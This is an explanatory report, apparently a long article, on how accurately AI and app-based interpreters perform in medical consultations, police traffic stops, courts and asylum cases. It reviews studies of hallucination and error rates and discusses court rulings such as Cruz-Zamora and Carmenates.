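Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, sorted the extra content they found in commercial translation by language models. Some of it was easy to recognize, such as endless repetition of a word, introductions like "Certainly!" and comments on the translation. The hardest additions to detect were only a word or two long. In one case, the English source referred to "its nuclear and ballistic missile program," and the model named North Korea in the Dutch translation, which was a reasonable guess but wasn't in the source. An AI interpreter would make the same kind of error if it replaced "my tablets" with the name of a common drug.

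*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 17 language models hallucinated in 33 to 60% of translations, but on a test set built specifically to make models fail, so the figure doesn't show how often they hallucinate in ordinary translation. It has been widely repeated, and Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* covered the results under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board." To build the test set, the researchers had four models translate about 4 million English sentences, each into one of 11 languages, which produced 16 million translations. They used three other models to detect hallucinations, had professional linguists check the results, and kept only the 5,435 cases that the linguists confirmed.

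When 17 models translated sentences that had already caused at least one model to hallucinate, most hallucinated on between 33% and 58% of them, and one did so on 84%. These figures include output in the wrong language and untranslated text as well as invented facts. The confirmed cases amount to about 1 in 3,000 of the original translations. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes hallucinations in ordinary translation as very rare, and reports that training on examples of them cut the rate by 96% on average.

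The risk in conversation may be higher than these averages, because the hallucination rate was highest for the shortest texts, at about 0.24% (1 in 400) for those under 50 characters. "Take one pill twice a day" has 25 characters. If each utterance carried that risk independently, a conversation with 100 short utterances would have about a 21% chance of containing at least one hallucination. This calculation only illustrates how rare errors accumulate. It is not an estimate for current AI interpreters, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and translated written text.

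### Losses between the application and the model

Applications often reach a language model through other software, such as programs that convert requests from one provider's format to another's so that developers can switch providers without rewriting the application. In *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) checked whether five of these programs preserve everything in a request. Of 685 converted requests, 127 (18.5%) were valid in the new format but had lost or changed information that the program could have kept, and the program gave no warning. Of 558 converted replies that arrived piece by piece, 203 caused an error or a corrupted message in at least one of OpenAI's official software libraries. The researchers wrote the requests for the test, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in real use.

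In a separate experiment, an instruction inserted partway through a conversation told the model to stop using a certain tool. One conversion program deleted the instruction, and another turned it into a message from the user. A small Gemini model refused to use the tool in all 11 versions of the test when the instruction was in place, but in none after it was deleted.

None of these tests involved interpreting, but the same risk applies to it. Suppose a hospital's application adds an instruction during a consultation: "The patient's daughter is now speaking. Translate only, and do not answer questions." If the conversion program deletes the instruction, the model may attribute the daughter's words to the patient or start answering her questions. If the program turns the instruction into a user's message, the model may translate it aloud. The hospital could test the model thoroughly and still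 miss the fault, which is in the software around the model.

### How errors combine

The patient's answer might pass through a cascade like this:

| Step | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient speaks | "Creo que no me tomé más de sesenta miligramos" | |
| Speech recognition | "Creo que no me tomé más de setenta miligramos" | Sixty became seventy |
| Translation | "I didn't take more than seventy milligrams" | The hedge disappeared |
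| Speech synthesis | The same English sentence in a steady voice | Her hesitant tone disappeared |

The translation kept the negation this time, but would have lost it if the software had cut the sentence at her pause. The speech synthesizer read its text perfectly, and the translation program received the wrong number from the previous step. Testing each part separately would therefore not reveal the full error.

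Suppose instead that each of the three steps is right 98% of the time, and that their errors are independent, meaning that a failure in one step makes a failure in another no more or less likely. The share of utterances that come through intact is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.94

About 6 in 100 utterances would contain an error, so a 20-utterance conversation would have about a 30% chance of being error-free.

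Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A mumbled sentence full of drug names is hard to recognize and hard to translate, so recognition and translation errors tend to occur in the same utterances. If they always did, 98% of utterances would be intact, but the remaining 2% would each contain several errors, probably in the most difficult parts of the conversation. A later step can also correct an earlier step's error. When a speaker called Egypt the region's biggest "FDI recipient," Zhao's recognition software transcribed it as "F recipient," but the translation model recovered the reference to foreign investment from context.

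The 98% is also unlikely to hold in every room. If noise meant that speech recognition got only 80% of utterances right, about 77% would come through intact, even if the other two steps worked as well as before. Adding a second recognition model to check the first might help less than expected. Several newer models were trained on transcripts that Whisper produced, so two models that agree on a sentence may share a mistake learned from Whisper. Zolkepli argues that filtering Whisper's inventions out of those transcripts doesn't solve the problem, because the new models are then never trained on examples where the correct output for a sound is no text.

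## How accurate are AI interpreters in medical consultations?

Human interpreters also make mistakes, some of them dangerous. Besides trained interpreters, hospitals use ad hoc interpreters, who are whoever is available, such as a relative or a nurse. An imperfect AI interpreter could therefore still be safer than a human one, depending on who would otherwise interpret.

### How often human interpreters make mistakes

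The best-known counts of interpreters' errors come from the pediatrician Glenn Flores and colleagues, who recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families in the United States and compared what people said with how it was interpreted. *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (2003) reports 396 errors in 13 visits, or about 30 per visit, roughly half of them omissions. The researchers judged that 53% of the hospital interpreters' errors could have affected the child's care, compared with 77% of the errors by ad hoc interpreters, who included an 11-year-old sibling. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, into her child's ears.

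Flores and colleagues studied 57 emergency department visits in *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (2012). They counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have had clinical consequences. The share was 12% for professional interpreters, 22% for ad hoc interpreters and 20% when there was no interpreter. Among professionals, it was 2% for those with at least 100 hours of training, while years of experience made no difference.

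In *Alterations During Medical Interpretation of ICU Family Conferences*, Pham, Thornton and colleagues (2008) studied meetings between intensive care staff and patients' families. There was a 55% chance that the interpreter would add, omit or otherwise change something in a given exchange, and the researchers thought that more than three quarters of these changes could matter.

All these figures depend on what the raters considered serious, which may partly explain why the two Flores studies differ so much. The Flores percentages are also shares of errors, not of utterances, so a professional's 12% isn't comparable to an AI interpreter getting 12% of its sentences wrong. A fair comparison requires both to interpret the same words.

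### Google Translate against trained interpreters

In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) compared the app with human interpreters on 14 passages of doctors' speech, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of real outpatient visits. A researcher read each passage aloud to Google Translate on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. The human interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English then translated every rendition back into English, and two researchers looked for differences from the original. A clinician who did not know which renditions came from the app decided which differences were clinically significant.

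The clinician found significant errors in 28 of the app's 84 renditions (33.3%) and in four of the interpreters' 84 (4.8%). The table shows how many of the 14 passages had a significant error in each language.

| Target language | Google Translate | Human interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |

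In one passage, the doctor mentioned something that applied every morning, even without a headache. The translation made this a condition, "If you don't have a headache every morning." In another, a test for autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, became a test for "self-prevention." A third of the passages were faulty, but the passages were long, so the share of faulty sentences was much lower. There was about one faulty passage for every 235 words of the doctor's speech.

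Three of the four significant human errors came from the Amharic interpreter, who did barely better than the app. The interpreters had completed four-week courses and worked locally, but none held national certification. A hospital therefore can't assume any trained person will outperform the software. In the other languages, however, the interpreters made one significant error in 70 passages, while the app made 24.

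The study has some weaknesses. One researcher checked the app's renditions and the other checked the interpreters', so a difference in strictness could have affected which passages reached the clinician. A mistake in the translation back into English would also have counted against the original rendition. The statistical tests treat the 84 renditions as independent, although they come from the same 14 passages. The abstract and main text also give different test results for the same comparison. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of eight to zero in Burmese. The gap in Spanish is two to zero, and the sample is too small to establish much.

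The study also didn't test the app in a live consultation. A researcher read aloud only the doctor's side of recordings from real visits, so the study provides no evidence about how well the app interprets a frightened or breathless patient. Feinberg and colleagues had posted an earlier version in March as *There's not an APP for That*, which reports the same error rates and so doesn't count as a second study.

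### LingualAI and the meaning of "non-inferior"

LingualAI is a cascade system that the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston built for clinics. It uses the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary to clean up the transcript before translating it. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), most of them from the same university, compared it with certified interpreters on three scripted ear, nose and throat appointments in English and Spanish. Native speakers recorded the 33 lines, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the translations from 1 to 5 without being told which were LingualAI's.

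The researchers wanted to know whether LingualAI was nearly as good as the interpreters. An ordinary statistical test is poorly suited to this, because a small study can easily miss a real difference, and failing to find one doesn't prove that two things are equal. In a non-inferiority test, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new option may be, which they call the margin. Singh and colleagues chose 0.30 points, partly because their clinicians thought that a larger drop would start to affect their confidence in a rendition. The new option passes only if the whole plausible range for the difference lies below the margin:

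difference = interpreters' average rating − LingualAI's average rating

LingualAI is non-inferior if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below 0.30.

The table shows 8 of the 12 qualities the clinicians rated. The differences come from matched pairs of ratings, so they don't always equal one average minus the other.

| Quality | Interpreters | LingualAI | Difference | Upper end | Non-inferior? |
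|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 4.87 | 4.73 | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 4.85 | 4.67 | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Overall quality | 4.81 | 4.23 | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |

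LingualAI fails the test on vocabulary. The estimated difference of 0.18 is within the margin, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.32, which is outside it. When Singh and colleagues tightened the margin to 0.20 and used just the two appointments with the most ratings, LingualAI passed only on terminology.

LingualAI therefore kept the meaning of these scripts nearly as well as the interpreters did, but it sounded worse. It paused in odd places and spoke reassuring words in a mechanical rhythm. The clinicians had much less confidence in it than its scores for meaning would justify, which suggests they judged it partly by its voice.

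A high average score for meaning doesn't establish safety, because it can hide a rare but serious error. If an AI interpreter reversed the meaning of one line out of 33, scoring 1 for that line and 5 for the rest, its average would be 4.88, higher than the certified interpreters' 4.82. The clinician in Feinberg and colleagues' study would have caught that line, but the system could still pass a non-inferiority test on average ratings.

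The LingualAI ratings are also uncertain. Agreement between the clinicians was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Eight clinicians rated the first appointment, but only four rated the third. Some clinicians probably recognized the synthetic voice, which Singh and colleagues think would have lowered LingualAI's ratings. On the other hand, the test was about as easy as medical interpreting can be, because the lines were scripted, there were no interruptions or background noise, and the language pair has plenty of training data.

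LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds per message, about two to five times the delay of a human simultaneous interpreter, though Singh and colleagues describe this as a normal conversational pause. In a consultation with 120 utterances, the delays would add up to almost 20 minutes. But a ten-minute conversation cost only three or four cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for a human interpreter by phone or video.

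### GPT-4o and unscripted speech

For *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 outpatient visits at a hospital in Taiwan, half in cardiology and half in pulmonology. They transcribed all 2,450 utterances word for word, including the repetitions, changes of direction and unfinished sentences typical of real patients' speech. They then translated the Chinese transcripts into Japanese with ChatGPT (using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o), Google Translate and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app.

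Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 of the utterances from 0 to 5, and 14 Japanese speakers living in Taiwan rated their satisfaction with 25. ChatGPT's median score was 5 on both measures, while Google Translate and UD Talk scored 2 on both. Google Translate and UD Talk are largely the same system, since UD Talk relies mainly on Google's translation technology, and they gave identical translations of 87% of the utterances.

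In one visit, a relative stumbled over the words for a patient's kidney test result. Google Translate and UD Talk both gave Japanese translations that mentioned the "index finger" of his kidney. ChatGPT correctly wrote that his kidney function was very poor. The interpreters said that ChatGPT often made implied meanings explicit and pieced together fragments of speech, sometimes much as a human interpreter would.

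This same ability can make a rendition less faithful. The relative went on to say that the patient really couldn't have any more injections, but in ChatGPT's Japanese, the relative reports having been told this. A doctor could reasonably conclude that a colleague had already ruled out injections, when the relative may only have been giving an opinion. An obviously wrong rendition, such as one about a kidney's finger, would at least have made the doctor ask again. The paper presents ChatGPT's rendition as the correct one and doesn't mention the addition.

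The researchers also helped ChatGPT by telling it who was speaking and which clinic the patient was visiting, and by giving it typed transcripts, so it never had to recognize speech. Google Translate received typed text too, while an assistant read the transcripts aloud to UD Talk. One of the researchers chose the utterances for rating after reviewing the translations, and left out any that all three systems had translated identically, so the scores don't describe a typical utterance. The interpreters also didn't rate a human's version alongside the others, so a median of 5 doesn't mean that ChatGPT matched a professional.

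### Older translation software and current models

These studies tested quite different systems, so their results are not a verdict on AI interpreters in general. Feinberg and colleagues tested Google Translate in early 2026 and describe it as mainly neural machine translation, the technology that came before language models, with some language model components added. By the time the study appeared in August, the same phone app also offered Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. LingualAI's translation step is also neural machine translation. Only Chao and colleagues tested a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

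None of the three studies included Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-Translate, DeepL's Aure v2 or any other speech-to-speech model. GPT-4o's results are a good reason to expect newer models to handle colloquial speech better than the app that Feinberg and colleagues tested. The results are much weaker evidence about a complete AI interpreter, which also has to recognize the patient's speech correctly and identify who is speaking.

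In *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) reviewed recent studies and found much less evidence on live speech translation than on written documents such as discharge instructions. Professional interpreters remained the benchmark for complex conversations. One study in the review found that adapting speech recognition and translation to medical language substantially improved both, but it used speech from medical teaching, which is more orderly than bedside conversation. Singh and colleagues also cite a study that compared three commercial apps with professional interpreters and found none of the apps suitable for safe two-way conversation.

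### Errors that reach the medical record

An interpreting error can also affect the patient's later care if it enters the medical record. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested whether two such products would copy a human interpreter's mistakes. Three medical students acted out five scripted visits as doctor, patient and interpreter, and the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. One scribe included 11 of them in its notes (55%), and the other included 12 (60%).

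Errors in interpreting the patient's words were the most likely to end up in the notes. One scribe copied eight of these ten errors, but only three of the ten errors in interpreting the doctor's words. The other copied all ten and two, respectively. One possible reason is that the scribes relied more on the English they heard than on the Spanish. When the interpreter changed "hot" to "sweat," for example, both scribes recorded sweating. But they didn't always ignore the Spanish. The interpreter once left out that a child was wheezing, and one scribe recorded it anyway.

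The low figures for the doctor's words do not rule out harm to patients. In one visit, the doctor recommended two Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter changed this to every four. Both scribes wrote six, so Rabotin and colleagues counted the error as not copied. But the patient would have believed that 12 tablets a day were safe instead of eight, and anyone who later checked the notes would have seen only the correct instruction.

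A scribe can also record an answer to a question that the patient never heard. One doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, both possible signs of bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both sets of notes recorded that the patient had neither. The next doctor to read them would have no reason to ask about black stools.

Such borderline cases could count as either copied errors or the scribe's own fabrications, and without them the rates fall to 45% and 55%. The rates cover only 20 invented errors and products from August 2025, so they don't show how often real notes contain an interpreter's mistakes. The study also didn't include an AI interpreter. If a hospital used one with a scribe, the scribe might have to work from speech that software had already misheard or mistranslated. Briva-Iglesias warns that errors accumulate this way as hospitals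 add more steps.

### What patients and clinicians think

*Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026), citing a 2024 review, reports that patients are often reassured by an AI interpreter even when it is imperfect, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance. The patients' reaction is understandable, since someone who expected to mime her symptoms can now describe them. But she can't check the translations, so her trust is evidence that she welcomes the system, not that it is accurate.

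Patients may care about accuracy as much as professional interpreters do. In the study by Chao and colleagues, 13 of the 14 Japanese speakers named faithful meaning as a key part of a good translation, though some would forgive clumsy grammar if they could follow the message. The professional interpreters had little tolerance for wrong medical terms or changes of meaning because they knew the possible consequences.

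In research on live voice translation cited by Feinberg and colleagues, health professionals said they had achieved their goals in more than 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%. Feinberg and colleagues think the gap shows that clinicians overestimate their success. It could equally mean that clinicians noticed the poor communication and still got the information they needed. The research relied on the professionals' own reports, so it can't show which explanation is right.

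Some clinicians are less cautious. Nisar (2026) writes in *The critical role of interpreters in patient care* that many think it is enough to book an interpreter or open a translation app. Cost also affects which tools clinicians use. Feinberg and colleagues chose Google Translate because it is the main tool in free and volunteer-run clinics that serve refugees and immigrants, where clinicians may use it every day despite serious doubts.

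### When no interpreter is available

AI interpreters are easiest to justify when a trained human interpreter can't arrive in time, as often happens in emergency departments. *Lost in translation* (Emerson, 2026), a column in the Irish Times on December 3, presented the technology as a good news story about AI. A newspaper column can't establish an error rate, but hospitals in Ireland and Northern Ireland have a problem that AI interpreters could help with.

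Mc Donagh reports in *Dublin hospital hired interpreters for foreign-language patients nearly 11,000 times* that Tallaght University Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 10,793 times in 17 months, for 64 languages. More than 90% of the bookings were for outpatients, whose appointments the hospital can plan for, unlike emergencies. St James's Hospital, also in Dublin, saw around 60,000 emergency patients in 2024. It wants a translation tool for urgent needs and for short appointments in which patients answer quick questions about their medical history, according to Echo Live's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*.

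The Southern Trust, which runs public health services in part of Northern Ireland, has introduced a handheld translation device in two emergency departments and in family doctors' practices. The trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024) says the device translates speech or text in up to 108 languages. It is about the size of a mobile phone, according to the BBC's *Translation tech tackles health language barriers*. The acting head of the emergency departments told Digital Health, in *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland*, that the devices let staff respond quickly when a patient arrives without a booked interpreter.

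Fast interpreting helps patients. A nurse who learns within a minute that a patient has chest pain can act on it, even if the translation is clumsy. The patient may also avoid having to describe intimate symptoms through a child or neighbor. Staff can see that they are able to talk with the patient and that care has started sooner, but they can't tell whether a translation is right. Their praise is therefore good evidence that the tools are fast, but poor evidence that they are accurate.

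For such patients, AI interpreters should be compared with the relative, bilingual cleaner or gestures that staff would otherwise rely on. In the 2012 study by Flores and colleagues, errors made with ad hoc interpreters, or with none, were nearly twice as likely to have potential consequences as errors made with professionals. An AI interpreter might well do better than an ad hoc interpreter or none, particularly in Spanish or Vietnamese. But Feinberg, Singh and Chao and their colleagues did not test ad hoc interpreters, so their results can't confirm this. In Burmese, where Google Translate made a clinically significant error in eight of 14 passages, a bilingual relative might be safer.

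Larger trials in hospitals are under way. Monash Health in Melbourne, where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is testing a live translation tool that it is developing with the company Heidi (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). The trial began with 10 common languages and covers both consultations and inpatient care. It could provide the missing evidence if the evaluators record the conversations and have bilingual clinicians check them, instead of relying on staff and patient satisfaction.

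## What has gone wrong in police stops, courts and asylum cases?

Courts often need the hesitations and self-corrections that a doctor can usually do without, because a judge or jury has to decide whether a witness who hesitates, changes a time or gives a vague answer is lying, guessing or frightened. CEPEJ's *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, therefore describe pauses, hesitations and false starts as part of the evidence. Interpreters should keep them, even though listeners tend to think that good interpreting is fluent. The guidelines add that silence or apparent inconsistency in a traumatized person may be a sign of stress rather than evasion.

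Interpreters need to take similar care with ambiguous statements. In one of CEPEJ's examples, a witness points at a photograph and says, "It happened right there." The judge asks where, the witness says it was at the entrance to the parking area, and the interpreter translates the clarified statement. An interpreter who supplied the location without asking would be giving evidence. Language models are good at filling such gaps. In the Taiwanese hospital study, GPT-4o pieced broken speech together into clear sentences, and LingualAI cleans up the transcript before translating it. These changes could help a doctor, but in court they could alter a witness's testimony.

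A model might also remove contradictions from testimony. Suppose a witness says that she left at nine and later says ten. A model that uses earlier answers to make sense of unclear words might translate the second answer as "nine", and the lawyers would not learn that she had contradicted herself. Courts should test for this before they use such a system.

In the United States, if a driver consents, police can search the car without a warrant or good reason to expect evidence of a crime inside. If the driver later challenges the search, the prosecution has to prove that the consent was voluntary. The driver's "yes" is weak evidence of that unless the court knows what the driver was asked.

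### How a lost "may" changes testimony

Suppose a prosecutor asks a Spanish-speaking witness who was outside the shop. The witness answers, "Lo vi... bueno, vi a alguien. Puede que fuera Daniel." An AI interpreter might produce any of these renditions:

| Rendition | What changed |
|---|---|
| "I saw him... well, I saw someone. It may have been Daniel." | Nothing |
| "I saw someone. It may have been Daniel." | The false start disappeared |
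| "I saw him... well, I saw someone. It was Daniel." | "May" disappeared |
| "I saw Daniel." | Both disappeared |

The second rendition reads best, and a listener would probably prefer it. But the false start, "I saw him", suggests that the witness began with a particular man in mind. The prosecutor might argue that she recognized Daniel and then tried to protect him, while the defense might argue that someone had given her his name beforehand. Neither lawyer can make their argument without hearing the false start.

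The third rendition turns the witness's guess into an identification, although the false start still hints at doubt. The fourth gives the defense no reason to ask how sure she was, and she can't object because she doesn't understand the English.

### Cruz-Zamora: "Can I search the car?"

In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether a driver questioned through Google Translate had agreed to a search. At about 3 a.m. on September 21, 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen and answered aloud.

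Wolting gave Cruz-Zamora a warning and said "Adios," but then asked more questions and learned that the car held $7,700 in cash. Wolting testified that he next typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car," and pointed to his own eyes and then to the car. By Wolting's account, Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

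A professional interpreter told the court that Google Translate turned "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means "to look for", so the Spanish is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Translated back into English, it came out as "Can I find the car." Cruz-Zamora, who was sitting in the patrol car when Wolting asked, testified that he hadn't understood that Wolting was asking for permission.

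Nobody could establish what Cruz-Zamora had read, because neither Wolting nor the software kept the questions or their translations. The patrol car's camera recorded his answers, but the interpreters had to reconstruct the Spanish questions from Wolting's memory of the English. On the recording, Cruz-Zamora says he doesn't understand, Wolting types something, and Cruz-Zamora says, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." One interpreter counted nine times during the stop when he said he didn't understand a question. Wolting had noticed a few of these but thought the answers generally fitted his questions.

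The court ruled that the government had not proved that Cruz-Zamora's consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given." He had stood by the road without protest during the search, but the court did not treat that as consent because he might have thought he was following an order.

The government also argued that Wolting had acted in good faith. Courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. The government blamed Google for the mistake and pointed out that an officer who speaks no Spanish couldn't check a human interpreter either. But a human interpreter could have noticed the driver's confusion, asked Wolting what he meant by "search," and later testified about the words used. The court decided that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get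 consent to a search, especially when more reliable options existed. It suppressed the evidence, so prosecutors could not use the drugs against Cruz-Zamora.

### Carmenates: answers that never came through

In December 2018 Trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates on a Pennsylvania highway. Carmenates spoke only Spanish, so the two men passed Hoy's phone back and forth, speaking into Google Translate. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (2021), Judge Dubow explained that the app stopped recording and started translating whenever a speaker paused or the other man interrupted. The same weakness can split "Creo que no me tomé más de sesenta miligramos" after the "no."

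When Hoy asked about his travel plans, Carmenates gave long answers. The app left many of them untranslated and reduced others to short, nonsensical English, such as "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat." A large toy bear was lying on top of the bags in the car, so Carmenates was probably giving a sensible explanation of his luggage. Hoy could judge only the app's English output, yet he testified that he had no trouble understanding the answers.

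Hoy then asked through the app whether he could "see" the luggage, and Carmenates said "sí." He opened the car and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a black duffel bag instead and gestured for him to open it. The bags held about 39 pounds of marijuana. Carmenates testified that he thought the trooper only wanted to see the luggage and didn't believe he could refuse.

The app may well have translated this request correctly. "See" is as vague in English as its Spanish equivalent, and a perfect interpreter would have kept it vague. Dubow criticized Hoy for choosing "see" over "search" or "examine" when he knew the app made mistakes. Hoy also had a Spanish consent form in his car and didn't use it.

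The trial judge suppressed the evidence, finding a "substantial language barrier." The judge also considered that Carmenates had stood in the cold without a jacket while Hoy sat in a heated car, and that Hoy never told him he could refuse. A panel of the Pennsylvania Superior Court reversed in September 2020, finding the consent valid. The court then withdrew the panel's ruling and reheard the case before nine judges, who upheld the suppression in December 2021. Prosecutors objected that Carmenates had dropped his challenge to admitting the app's output. Dubow answered that a court may admit a machine translation and still give it little weight.

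### Why similar stops end differently

In July 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a search after another conversation through Google Translate (Griffin, 2025, *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*). A Kentucky trooper typed questions into the app, and the driver, Ceja-Torres, read them in Spanish and answered in English. He nodded when asked for permission to search. The trooper testified that other drivers had been obviously confused when the app's translation failed. Ceja-Torres showed no confusion, and the court found no evidence of a mistranslation.

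The trooper's experience is weaker evidence than it sounds because he could notice only the failures that made people look confused. A driver who reads a fluent but mistranslated question may answer it confidently, and the trooper would count the exchange as a success.

Ceja-Torres also submitted screenshots in which the app translated "search" with the Spanish word for "register." The judges dismissed this as a hypothetical problem. If the word was *registrar*, the translation may have been correct, because that verb means both "to register" and "to search," and Spanish speakers commonly use it for police searches. Checking a translation by translating it back can therefore make a good translation look wrong to someone who doesn't speak Spanish.

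The government had to prove consent in both the Kansas and Kentucky cases. The missing questions counted against it in Kansas. In Kentucky, the lack of any proven mistranslation counted against the driver, partly because appeals judges defer to the trial court's view of the facts. A defendant may therefore need a record of the translation even though he had no way to make one.

The driver's actions can also matter more than the quality of the Spanish translation. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) describes a Texas trooper who asked "Can I look? Can I search?" in English, pointed to his eyes, and also used "¿Puedo buscar?", which he had found with Google Translate. The driver opened the trunk. A court accepted that search in 2017, but the Kansas court later treated Cruz-Zamora's case as different because he had done nothing comparable to show that he understood.

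Courts sometimes admit evidence even after finding that the translation was inadequate. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports that in October 2021 a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled Google Translate insufficient for obtaining consent, but still let prosecutors use the fentanyl the officer found. According to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*, the judge considered an accurately translated consent form the "gold standard" when there is no interpreter. An expert can check such a form once, before anyone uses it, and prosecutors can later show the court exactly what the driver read.

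Cruz-Zamora and Carmenates both involved versions of Google Translate that predated today's language models. In the Kansas case, an interpreter testified that the app could not take context into account, which is no longer a fair description of the technology. Given the context of a traffic stop, a current model would probably choose a better verb than *buscar*. But it would not by itself preserve the questions, make a vague request precise or add that the driver may refuse.

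### AI interpreters on body cameras

Some police officers now wear body cameras that translate speech, so they no longer need to pass a phone back and forth. Stockton became one of the first large California cities to adopt them in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Stockton police roll out AI-powered body cameras that translate over 50 languages*. Delaware's state troopers are also adopting AI translation, but Sanchez (2026) reports in *State troopers use AI translation tech, costs prohibit other departments’ use* that other departments there can't afford it.

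KIRO 7's *Redmond officer uses A.I. bodycam to translate at traffic stop* (2026) describes a potentially confusing stop in Washington State that became a fairly normal encounter. That helps a driver who would otherwise have to guess what an armed officer wants. But a smooth conversation doesn't show that the translation was accurate, since Hoy also thought his conversation had gone well. A bilingual reviewer would have to compare the original speech with the translations to check.

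A body camera that stored both would make that comparison easy, and would have settled the main factual dispute in the Kansas case. A police department should confirm that its cameras do this before relying on them, and must also decide when officers have to stop using the device to translate. A traffic stop can move from "Where are you going?" to "May I search your car?" in a minute, and the second question needs a far more dependable translation than the first.

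### Asylum interviews and translated documents

Officials who decide asylum claims often have little evidence beyond the applicant's own account, so they check closely whether it stays consistent. Shehadeh (2026) describes how this goes wrong with human interpreters in the United Kingdom. The Home Office, the interior ministry, obtains interpreters through a contractor and an agency, and the applicant has no say in the choice. Different interpreters often work at different hearings, so the recorded testimony can change even when the applicant's story hasn't. The Home Office then treats the difference as the applicant's inconsistency.

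Even if the same AI interpreter is used at every hearing, its translations can vary, because language models can translate one sentence in several ways and companies update the models. An asylum applicant could describe an attacker in the same words at two interviews and have the description translated as "soldier" in one and "armed man" in the other.

Most reported machine translation errors in asylum cases involve documents, not live interviews. Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* describes an Afghan refugee's claim in which "I" became "we." The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, reports that the authorities denied an Afghan woman's claim after such a change. Both accounts probably describe the same case. The error is small, but an official who reads "we were beaten" and then hears "I was alone" may conclude that the applicant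 is lying.

People have also used language models to translate documents for tribunals. In *AA v SOSHD*, a barrister's commentary on a British asylum case, Lee (2026) discusses how much weight a tribunal should give a witness letter translated with ChatGPT, and the need to check documents before filing them. A written translation is easier to check than live interpreting because the original still exists, and anyone who doubts the translation can ask a translator to read the original.

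That safeguard works only if someone uses it. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian construction worker's "good morning" post into Hebrew as "attack them." rpstranslations (2026) recounts in *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, a professional interpreter's roundup, that Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. According to reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original post before the arrest.

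There is less evidence about live conversations. Ariel Koren, who founded the volunteer translators' group Respond Crisis Translation, told the news site Context about lawyers who missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. This seems to have been a live interview, and the harm came from the app's breakdowns rather than a mistranslation. The Lowy Institute also states that courts have dealt with people using only machine translation, but it names no case, so the claim is hard to assess.

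### How common are these failures?

Court cases can show how a translation failed and what happened to the person afterward, but not how often such failures happen. A judge writes an opinion about a search only if the police found something, prosecutors brought charges and the defendant challenged the evidence. A driver who misunderstood the question but had nothing in the trunk therefore doesn't appear in these cases.

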